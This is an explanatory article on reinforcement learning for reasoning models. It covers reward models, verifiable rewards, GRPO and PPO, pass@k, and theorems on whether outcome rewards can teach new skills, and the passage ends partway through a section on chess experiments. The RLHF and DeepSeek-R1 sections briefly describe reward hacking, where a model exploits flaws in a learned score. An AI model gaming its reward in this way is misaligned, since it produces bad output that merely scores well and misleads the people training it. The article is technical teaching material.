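# How far outcome rewards and policy gradients can improve AI reasoning, and what could replace them

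## How reasoning models are trained with rewards

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. Most of that extra training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a rule scores each attempt, and an update changes the network's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

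Developers don't show the model correct solutions in this loop, so they need only a way to score its attempts. However, the model has to produce a good attempt by chance before training can reinforce it, and much of the disagreement about the method stems from this requirement.

### Rollouts and reward models

A model generates an answer one token at a time. It outputs probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The complete attempt, including the working and the answer, is called a *rollout*. Because each draw is random, a second run on the same problem usually gives a different rollout.

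*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes this loop in the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy (the rule that picks actions) is the language model. The next state is the old text plus the new token, so all the randomness comes from how the model picks tokens. The reward is typically zero at every token except the last, where the whole rollout receives a single number called the *outcome reward*.

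For most of what people ask a chatbot, no formula supplies such a number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, set the classic pattern for getting one from human judgement. About 40 contractors provided demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the rankings. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, that training minimises

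$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores is then the log odds that a labeler prefers the first response, so a gap of 1 means a 73% chance. In the last step the researchers let the fine-tuned model answer about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, scored the answers with the reward model, and updated the model by policy gradient to raise the scores.

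This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and its weak point is the reward model. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the network that predicts their choices adds further error. If a model is trained too hard against an approximate score, it learns to produce bad text that scores well, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from a frozen copy of the model. In *Lecture 3* of a course on training models after pretraining, Lambert calls that penalty critical in RLHF because the model will exploit any flaw in a learned score.

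### Verifiers in place of reward models

Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests allow a much simpler score. Lambert gives two examples in *Lecture 5* of the same course. A model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 receives a reward of 1 if the number extracted from its answer is 77. A model asked to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers receives the reward if the function gives 55 for the tenth one. A program that checks answers in this way is called a *verifier*.

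Training on these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models. *Tulu 3* kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct response and zero otherwise. The training used roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them school and competition mathematics and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. Test scores rose in all three targeted areas, but the average across other tests did not always rise. Adding the reward model's score to the verifier's did worse than using the verifier alone. The report introduced RLVR as a novel method, while noting that it can be seen as a simplified form of earlier ways of training models to reason.

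*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made it the standard recipe. The company took a pretrained model, skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, and trained it with two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. During 10,400 updates, each using 16 rollouts on each of 32 questions, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its rollouts grew longer as training progressed and began to include checking and backtracking that no one had demonstrated to it.

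The team avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large training runs. They did use neural reward models to train the later DeepSeek-R1 on general requests, which have no verifier, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use risked the same problem. A verifier is harder to fool, but it checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches 77 by a wrong argument gets the same reward as one that reaches it by a sound argument.

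### The policy gradient

The score has to change the model's parameters, written $\theta$, and a string comparison or a unit test has no derivative to pass back through the network. The simplest way round this is a method called REINFORCE. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model produces rollout $y$ for problem $x$, and $R(y)$ the reward. The quantity to raise is the average reward,

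$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y).$$

Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. By the chain rule $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, and

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

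The last step works because the probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $y_t$, each conditional on the text before it, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own rollouts, so we can estimate it by sampling, without differentiating $R$.

Each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes one sampled token more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this is the same gradient as in ordinary training on text, except that the model generates the text and each response is weighted by its reward.

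Weighting each rollout's gradient by its raw reward makes the gradient estimate noisy. If every rollout on an easy problem earns 1, for example, REINFORCE pushes up the probability of all of them, which serves no purpose. Subtracting a baseline $b$, an estimate of the expected reward on the problem, removes much of the noise. It doesn't change the average gradient, because $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 1$ for any parameters, so $b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$. The reward minus the baseline is called the *advantage*, and it measures how much better the rollout did than expected.

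InstructGPT got its baseline from yet another network, a value model that predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with it. A value model is typically about as large as the model in training, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the end. The replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ rollouts on the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline:

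$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

GRPO originally took its scores from a learned reward model. DeepSeek-R1 later paired it with a verifier at scale.

GRPO also inherits a safety device from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which InstructGPT and Tülu 3 had used. Rollouts are expensive. Lambert puts the compute for generating them at 5 to 14 times the compute for training in the case of Olmo 3, an open reasoning model. So there is a strong incentive to take several updates from one batch, but after the first update the rollouts come from a model that no longer exists. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that naive reuse often wrecks the policy. Their remedy tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the current model and under the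 model that sampled it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token had probability 0.10 when the model sampled it, the formula rewards raising that probability only up to 0.12 when the token's advantage is positive, and lowering it only to 0.08 when the advantage is negative. This value of $\varepsilon$ did best in tests on seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Training averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without a limit. The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters less when updates stay close to the sampling model, and it varies a lot in practice. The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used an $\varepsilon$ of 10.

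### Eight rollouts, two of them correct

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each incorrect one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages add up to zero.

GRPO then assigns a rollout's advantage to every token in it. If a correct rollout spends 2,000 of its 6,000 tokens on a dead end, those tokens get the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. If a failed rollout is flawless until an arithmetic slip in its last line, all the good reasoning before the slip gets −0.58. These errors tend to average out because useful steps appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, but this takes many rollouts. Plain GRPO doesn't try to work out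 which steps deserve the credit, a problem called *credit assignment*.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Standard deviation of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A lone success or a lone failure gets a large weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with 0-or-1 rewards, a GRPO step on a problem equals the standard deviation in the last column times the difference between the average direction of the correct rollouts and that of the incorrect ones. The step is strongest when half the rollouts are correct and vanishes when all are correct or all are incorrect.

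In the unanimous case the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations set every advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent rollouts is unanimous with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

At a 1% success rate, the chance that all eight rollouts fail is $0.99^8 \approx 0.92$. About 92% of groups on such a problem therefore provide no training signal, even though the model has the most to learn from problems like this. Larger groups reduce that share slowly, to 85% with the 16 rollouts used for DeepSeek-R1 and 53% with the 64 used for DeepSeekMath. The same arithmetic applies to problems the model solves 99% of the time. At a 50% success rate, less than 1% of groups of eight provide no signal.

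This happens in real runs. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a case in which 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point of training, so the model effectively stopped learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such runs, adds that fewer problems remain useful as a model improves, because the easy ones become all-correct while the hard ones stay all-wrong. It recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step, since the other training curves can look healthy after learning has stopped. Many teams now discard unanimous groups and sample replacements, which saves computation but doesn't help the model learn to solve problems it always gets wrong.

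### Pass@k, coverage, KL divergence and sharpening

Whether training has given a model something new depends on what it could do before, and a single attempt per problem is a poor guide to that. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. Making exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew a larger number $n$ of samples per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged over problems

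$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples in which every sample is wrong. For the eight rollouts above, with $k = 4$, it is $15/70$, so the estimate of pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$. The simpler formula $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives 0.68, and it underestimates pass@k on average for any $k$ above 1. Over repeated experiments, the average of the binomial formula equals the true value.

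One version of Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem and 77.5% with 100. Chen and colleagues found that a low sampling temperature, which concentrates the draws on likely tokens, was best for one attempt, and that a high temperature was best for 100. Comparing two models over many attempts therefore partly measures how varied their samples are.

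*Coverage* is the set of problems a model solves within a stated number of attempts, and pass@k measures that set as a share of the test. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for the share itself. Two models can have the same pass@k and cover different problems. To make use of coverage, someone still has to pick a correct attempt out of the $k$, which is easy with a verifier and can be very hard without one.

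To say how far training has moved a model, researchers use the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. For a 90:10 split and an even split, it is 0.37 in one order and 0.51 in the other. In RLHF, the penalty that keeps a model close to its frozen copy is a KL divergence multiplied by a coefficient. With verifiers, the coefficient tends to be small (0.001 in DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.04 in DeepSeekMath), and developers often set it to zero for single-turn mathematics because the model has less to exploit.

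*Sharpening* means making answers that the starting model already produces more frequent, without adding new ones. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) formally defines the term more narrowly, as shifting a model toward the responses it is already more certain of, with no outside check. The broader sense is more useful here because RLVR has an outside check. If training increases the correct rollouts on a problem from two in eight to all eight, pass@1 on that problem rises from 25% to 100%. This is a large practical gain, but it is still sharpening because the problem was already within the starting model's coverage at eight attempts.

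### Two questions

Doubts about how much RLVR adds to a model's abilities date back to *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy by majority vote over many samples but did not raise pass@k. The team concluded that the training seemed to have promoted correct answers already among the model's likely outputs rather than improved its fundamental abilities.

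Recent evidence is mixed on whether a scalar reward, one number per rollout, can add reasoning that the starting model lacked. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that, in arithmetic, RLVR changes the distribution of final outputs but leaves the model's internal representations of its reasoning errors mostly unchanged. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that some problems that the starting model could not solve become solvable during training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) treats the question as unsettled and finds that a sampling method that sharpens the starting model without any training did not consistently reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning on AIME problems. These results conflict less than they seem to, because "new reasoning" can mean a new internal mechanism, a newly solved problem, or anything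 that sharpening alone cannot supply.

The second question is whether some other signal would add reasoning more efficiently or more reliably. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information about a rollout that may run to thousands of tokens, and *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it gives no hint of how to revise a failed attempt. Process reward models score each step, a teacher model can supply target probabilities at every token, and written feedback can identify the error. But more information per rollout does not necessarily make training better. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained models to imitate copies of themselves that had seen extra information, such as a solution or an error message, the gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems, and plain GRPO did better on new programming problems. The two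 questions also need separate answers, because a richer signal could reach the same coverage in a tenth of the rollouts and still add nothing that the starting model could not already do.

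## What theory says outcome rewards can teach

In 2025 and 2026, several groups proved theorems about whether a scalar reward can add reasoning that the starting model lacked. Some of the results appear to contradict one another, mostly because the groups made different assumptions about the task, the data and the model.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single problem. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the starting model produces rollout $y$, $r(y)$ the reward, and $\beta$ the coefficient of the KL penalty. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

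$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find it, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

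The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is what statisticians call an exponential tilt of the starting policy. It multiplies each rollout's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

With a 0-or-1 reward, every correct rollout gets the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$, and a success rate of $p$ becomes

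$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

For $\beta = 0.2$ the factor is $e^5 \approx 148$. A success rate of 1% becomes $1.48/(0.99+1.48) \approx 60\%$, a rate of 0.01% becomes about 1.5%, and a rate of zero stays at zero. Correct rollouts keep their relative frequencies, so if the starting model produced one correct proof ten times as often as another, the trained model does too.

In this idealised picture, RLVR only sharpens the starting model. *On the Limits of RLVR* similarly interprets it as a conservative reweighting of that model, and presents a proof that training mostly preserves the model's support, the set of rollouts to which it gives non-zero probability.

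However, the penalty is a loose constraint in practice. A language model gives every token some probability, so no rollout starts at exactly zero, and $\beta$ is usually far below 0.2. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), which tests training curricula for hard problems, set $\beta$ to 0.001, as DeepSeek-R1 did, so the factor is $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$. At that optimum, a correct rollout with a starting probability of $10^{-100}$ would end up with nearly all the probability. The practical limit is how much sampling it takes to find a correct rollout. Training never reaches the optimum because it has to find one first, and that experiment sampled only eight rollouts per problem.

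### Bits per rollout

Each reward also carries little information. If a rollout succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This peaks at one bit, when $p = 0.5$, however long the rollout is. At a 1% success rate, a success carries 6.6 bits but is rare, and a failure carries only 0.014 bits because it was the expected result. The average is 0.08 bits.

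*Unlocking the Unsolvable* used 128 problems per update, with eight rollouts per problem and up to 8,192 tokens per rollout. The resulting 1,024 rewards carry at most 1,024 bits about what the verifier accepts, and about 83 bits if 1% of the rollouts succeed. For comparison, specifying a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, proves that picking one of $N$ finished candidates provides at most $\log_2 N$ bits about the verifier, or three bits for eight candidates. It adds that so few bits can still correspond to a large difference in score. The same reasoning applies within a run. If a model already has eight ways to approach a type of problem, three bits are enough to identify the best one, but specifying an unfamiliar solution with 20 steps and ten options at each step takes $20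 \log_2 10 \approx 66$ bits.

So a low information rate makes learning something new take much more training than sharpening, but doesn't rule it out. A thousand updates at 83 bits each add up to 83,000 bits, far more than the 66 needed for that solution. But the rate falls sharply when successes become rare. At a success rate of one in a million, a rollout's reward carries about 0.00002 bits.

### The base-model barrier

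Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, worked out how the cost of training depends on the starting model, which they call the base model. Their theorems need a simplified setting:

- A fixed feature map turns the prompt, the text so far and a candidate next token into a vector. Training adjusts only one set of linear weights on that vector, which is like freezing a transformer and training its last layer.
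- Each prompt has exactly one correct response, $N$ tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of $k$ tokens. The reward is 1 for that response and 0 for anything else.
- Some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token above every alternative by at least a margin $\gamma$, as long as the text so far is correct.

The last condition guarantees that the model can represent a perfect solution, so the theorems concern only the cost of finding it.

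Suppose the starting model produces the correct response with probability $\alpha$. A variant of policy gradient can then raise that probability to $1-\varepsilon$ with roughly

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward queries, leaving out logarithmic factors. The $1/\alpha$ term is the expected wait for a first success. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove a matching lower bound: on the hardest tasks in this setting, no algorithm that uses the same starting model and outcome rewards can do much better.

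This is manageable when $\alpha$ is 1% but prohibitive when the starting model does no better than guessing, because $\alpha$ is then about $k^{-N}$ and the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the response. The same holds for average accuracy. To push the error rate below 5%, for example, training has to succeed on prompts near the 5th percentile of the starting model's success probability, and the number of queries scales with one over the probability at that percentile.

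Better pretraining doesn't avoid this problem in the worst case. There, any pretraining method that uses too few examples to reach the target error directly also leaves the model doing no better than guessing on those bottom prompts. Outcome rewards then add little, because they aren't needed if pretraining has already reached the target and require exponential resources if it hasn't.

Step rewards remove the exponential growth in queries with response length. If a verifier reports after every token whether the response is still correct, the learner can try tokens at one position until one passes, keep it, and move on. The numbers of tries at each position then add instead of multiplying, so the worst case needs on the order of $N \times k$ queries rather than $k^N$.

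The table shows the average number of attempts needed to solve a 20-step problem once, for different chances of choosing correctly at each step. Each step has ten choices, only one of which is right.

| Chance of the right choice at each step | Chance that all 20 are right | Rollouts per success with an outcome reward | Choices tried with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (guessing) | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{20}$ | 200 |
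| 50% | 0.0001% | about 1,000,000 | 40 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 87 | 25 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 | 22 |

The barrier matters a lot in the top two rows and hardly at all in the bottom one. If a model is already reliable at each step, step rewards do little to help it search, although they may still help with credit assignment.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested the theory in a simulation with 128-token responses and a 32-token vocabulary. After pretraining, four of the 32 groups of prompts had a success probability below $10^{-12}$. These four stayed at zero over 4,000 updates with outcome rewards, while step rewards raised their average.

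They also compared Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, with its pretrained version on 500 mathematics problems, taking 64 samples per problem. Neither model produced a correct answer on the hardest problems. This is weak evidence for an exponential barrier, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would fail all 64 attempts about half the time. Some of these problems could therefore be well within reach of training.

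### Why another theorem finds almost no gap

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) seem to show the opposite in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, which proves that in their setting, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps $H$.

They start from a fixed dataset of $n$ rollouts. Each step has a hidden reward, and the dataset records only the sum for each rollout. Their method searches a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate step-reward functions for the one whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the data to any algorithm that needs them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

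$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes that action in that state to how often the policy that produced the data did.

This can work because shared states prevent a fitted function from overrating an early step and underrating a later one by the same amount. Suppose many rollouts pass through the same state, arriving by route A or B and leaving by route C or D. If the function overrates A and underrates C by the same amount, the totals for A followed by C still match, but those for A followed by D are too high.

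In the 20-step problem, $C$ depends heavily on how a state is defined. Suppose the data come from random choices and the target policy always chooses correctly. If the state is only the step number, the target policy makes the correct choice at each step ten times as often as that choice appears in the data, so $C = 10$. If the state includes every earlier choice, the target policy reaches the end of the correct solution $10^{20}$ times as often as this happens in the data, so $C = 10^{20}$.

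For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues point out that in this token-by-token setup, their coverage measure essentially reduces to coverage of complete rollouts. Their bound then contains the same exponential as the barrier theorem, so the two results don't conflict.

Even with a more compact description of the state, the result doesn't apply to pass-or-fail problems, because the theorem also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. Random attempts provide useful information when the dataset records how many of the 20 choices were right, but almost all of them score zero when it records only whether all 20 were right.

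In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) show that when the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, replacing step labels with that total multiplies the number of rollouts needed by $H$. When success requires every step to succeed, the number can grow like $2^H$, even with $C$ no larger than 2. In that case, with 20 two-way choices, any method needs at least 262,144 rollouts to guarantee an expected success rate within one eighth of the best possible.

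Adding a flag to the state that records whether every choice so far was right would restore the sum. But random data almost never reach the last step with the flag still set, so in the ten-choice problem $C$ goes back to $10^{20}$, and the coverage assumption fails instead of the additive one.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu attribute the contrast to search. Fitting a reward model to existing rollouts may take only a modest amount of data, but the learner must then find a response that the reward model scores highly, which can take exponentially many queries.

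Outcome rewards can also make short tasks hard to learn. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that collect their own rollouts in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. Given good coverage, outcome rewards again did almost as well as step rewards. But they also constructed a two-step task with $d$ reward parameters where learning from step rewards takes on the order of $d^2$ attempts, while learning from outcome rewards takes exponentially many in $d$.

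*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) examines how hard it is to judge an early step from the final result, in factory inspection as well as AI reasoning. The signal a step leaves in the outcome is multiplied by a factor $\eta$ with each later step. If one wrong step ruins the answer, $\eta$ is the chance of getting a step right. With 10,000 samples and the signal strength from Emadi's factory example, outcomes can help evaluate a step up to about 72 steps from the end when $\eta = 0.9$. At $\eta = 0.99$, the same formula gives about 750 steps.

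Sampling more rollouts from the same point extends this range only a little, because their results are correlated. With a pairwise correlation of 0.1, any number of rollouts is equivalent to at most ten independent ones. Outcome rewards therefore work for long solutions mainly when the model is already reliable at each step.

### Advantages as step rewards

Step rewards can be computed from a policy's chance of success, without a human or a separate checker. For any policy $\mu$, let $V$ be the probability that it reaches a correct answer from the current point in a solution. The advantage of a step is the change in $V$ that the step causes.

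Suppose $\mu$ succeeds 25% of the time from the start of a problem. The first step raises this to 60%, the second lowers it to 50%, and the third gives the correct answer. The advantages are +0.35, −0.10 and +0.50. They add up to 0.75, the final reward of 1 minus the initial 0.25. The sum is −0.25 for any rollout that ends in a wrong answer.

The intermediate values always cancel in this way, so the total advantage equals the outcome reward minus a constant that no policy can change. The policy that maximises the total advantage therefore also maximises the outcome reward, whichever $\mu$ supplied the values. Jia and colleagues prove this more generally and show that small errors in the estimated advantages cause only a limited loss. One can estimate the advantages by letting $\mu$ continue many times from each intermediate point and counting the successes.

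Using the success probability itself as the step reward, rather than the change in it, can favor rollouts that end in wrong answers. A rollout that passes through two points with a 90% chance of success and then gives a wrong answer gets a total reward of $0.9 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.8$. One that passes through points with 20% and 30% chances and then gives the right answer gets only $0.2 + 0.3 + 1 = 1.5$. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which the best policy under such rewards falls short of the true optimum by at least a third of the maximum reward.

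Advantages can show which steps helped, but they don't overcome the base-model barrier. If $\mu$ never succeeds from any intermediate point it reaches, every estimated advantage is zero. The verifier in the barrier theorem is more powerful because it recognises a correct partial solution even if no rollout has completed one. Trained process reward models can resemble either the advantage estimates or this verifier, depending on where their labels come from.

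### When gains at pass@1 must cost pass@k

The theorems so far concern the cost of gaining a new solution. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, asks when training must make some problems harder to solve. Liu treats a model as a mixture of strategies that it uses across all problems. Strategy $j$ has a fixed chance of solving each problem and an average success rate $f_j$ over all of them. Training changes only how often the model uses each strategy, through the same exponential tilt as before:

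$$w_j \propto w_j^{\text{start}}\, e^{\tau f_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the share of attempts that use strategy $j$ and $\tau$ grows with training.

Suppose strategy A always solves nine problems out of ten, and strategy B always solves the tenth and nothing else. The starting model uses A in 80% of its attempts and B in 20%. Training shifts the split to 98% and 2%.

| Attempts per problem | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
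|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 88.4% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 95.8% | 90.8% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 92.8% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt and clearly worse with four or more. It can still solve the tenth problem, but it needs 50 attempts on average instead of five.

Liu proves that this crossover must happen under a condition called fine coverage, which holds when the problems with the lowest starting success rate can be solved only by strategies whose average success rate is below the starting model's pass@1. In the example, B's average is 10% and pass@1 is 74%. The tilt always takes weight away from strategies below that level, so the success rate on the hardest problems falls further. With many attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from these problems, and pass@k falls below the starting model's.

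A weaker condition guarantees a smaller loss. If every strategy can solve at least one problem that no other strategy can, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. This need not cause a crossover, because the model may still solve the affected problems easily. The paper's subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", therefore overstates what the theorem proves.

Liu also gives an example in which no problem's success rate falls. Each of two specialist strategies always solves its own problem, solves the other's 90% of the time, and solves a third problem half the time. A generalist strategy solves the first two problems 96% of the time and always solves the third. Suppose a model uses the first specialist for 60% of its attempts and the second for 40%. Switching entirely to the generalist keeps the success rate on the first problem at 96%, and raises it from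 94% to 96% on the second and from 50% to 100% on the third. A broadly useful habit, such as checking each calculation, might work like this in a real model.

### How the assumptions compare with real training

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. This follows from the assumption that the model has a fixed list of strategies with fixed success rates. The theorem therefore covers training that only changes how often the model tries each strategy, and doesn't apply if training improves a strategy or combines two into a new one. The measured pass@k curves that Liu examined cross on one benchmark but not on another.

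The barrier theorem is limited in a different way, because its lower bound applies to the hardest task that fits the assumptions, with features that never change. Real training also updates the features, and mathematics problems have much in common. Real problems also have many correct rollouts, so the relevant $\alpha$ is their combined probability, which can be far larger than the probability of any single token sequence.

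A verifier that checks only the final answer makes success even more common but less informative. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess earns the reward about once in a thousand attempts. A model doesn't need exponentially many attempts to get that reward, but the reward reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess.

The most important difference is that all problems share the same parameters in a real network, so an update from one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. The calculation showing that a zero success rate stays at zero treats each problem separately. According to Liu, a crossover is possible because parameters are shared, since no problem's success rate would ever fall if every problem had its own independent policy and training followed the exact gradient. But sharing can also raise the success rate on a problem that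 has never produced a reward.

At 50% accuracy per step, the model needs about a million rollouts on average to solve the 20-step problem once, but only 32 to solve a five-step problem that uses the same skill. If training on five-step problems raises accuracy to 90% per step, the model will solve the 20-step problem about once in eight attempts, even though it never received a reward for that problem.

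*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses this effect in a small transformer trained with REINFORCE and outcome rewards. The model can already perform the basic operations and has to learn to chain them. When the training set contains a smooth range of difficulties, progress on easier problems produces a usable gradient on slightly harder ones. If the range has large gaps, the model stalls for long periods before improving abruptly.

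*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves a related result for an algorithm that builds long solutions out of shorter blocks. The starting model needs a reasonable chance of getting a block right, but not the whole solution. For the 20-step problem with random guessing, five-step blocks would reduce the search from $10^{20}$ attempts to about $10^5$ per block.

These results are consistent with the barrier theorem because they assume a structure that the theorem's worst case lacks. If the starting model's success rate on a hard problem is near zero, outcome rewards on that problem alone will teach it almost nothing. But the model may still learn to solve the problem if the training data also include easier problems that use the same skills.

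## Experiments in which the pretraining data are known

Public models are poorly suited to testing whether outcome rewards can teach a new skill, because nobody outside the companies that made them knows what their pretraining text contained. If a model starts to solve a type of problem after RLVR, outsiders can't tell whether the method was absent from that text, appeared rarely, or was spelled out many times.

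To avoid this problem, some researchers pretrain a small model from scratch on data they generated or selected themselves. Others take a public model and invent a task with made-up names or rules. The model's pretraining data can't have included that exact task, although they may have included something similar.

### Chess from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran the whole training process on chess. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The corpus held 54 billion tokens, and they removed every game that contained a position from the puzzles used later for training or testing.

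Game records contain no reasoning, so the team then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 puzzles with synthetic reasoning. To produce it, they sampled several continuations of each position from a pretrained model, merged those that shared opening moves into a tree, and wrote out the tree branch by branch, followed by the correct solution. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles. A rollout received a reward of 1 if every move matched the single accepted solution and 0 otherwise.

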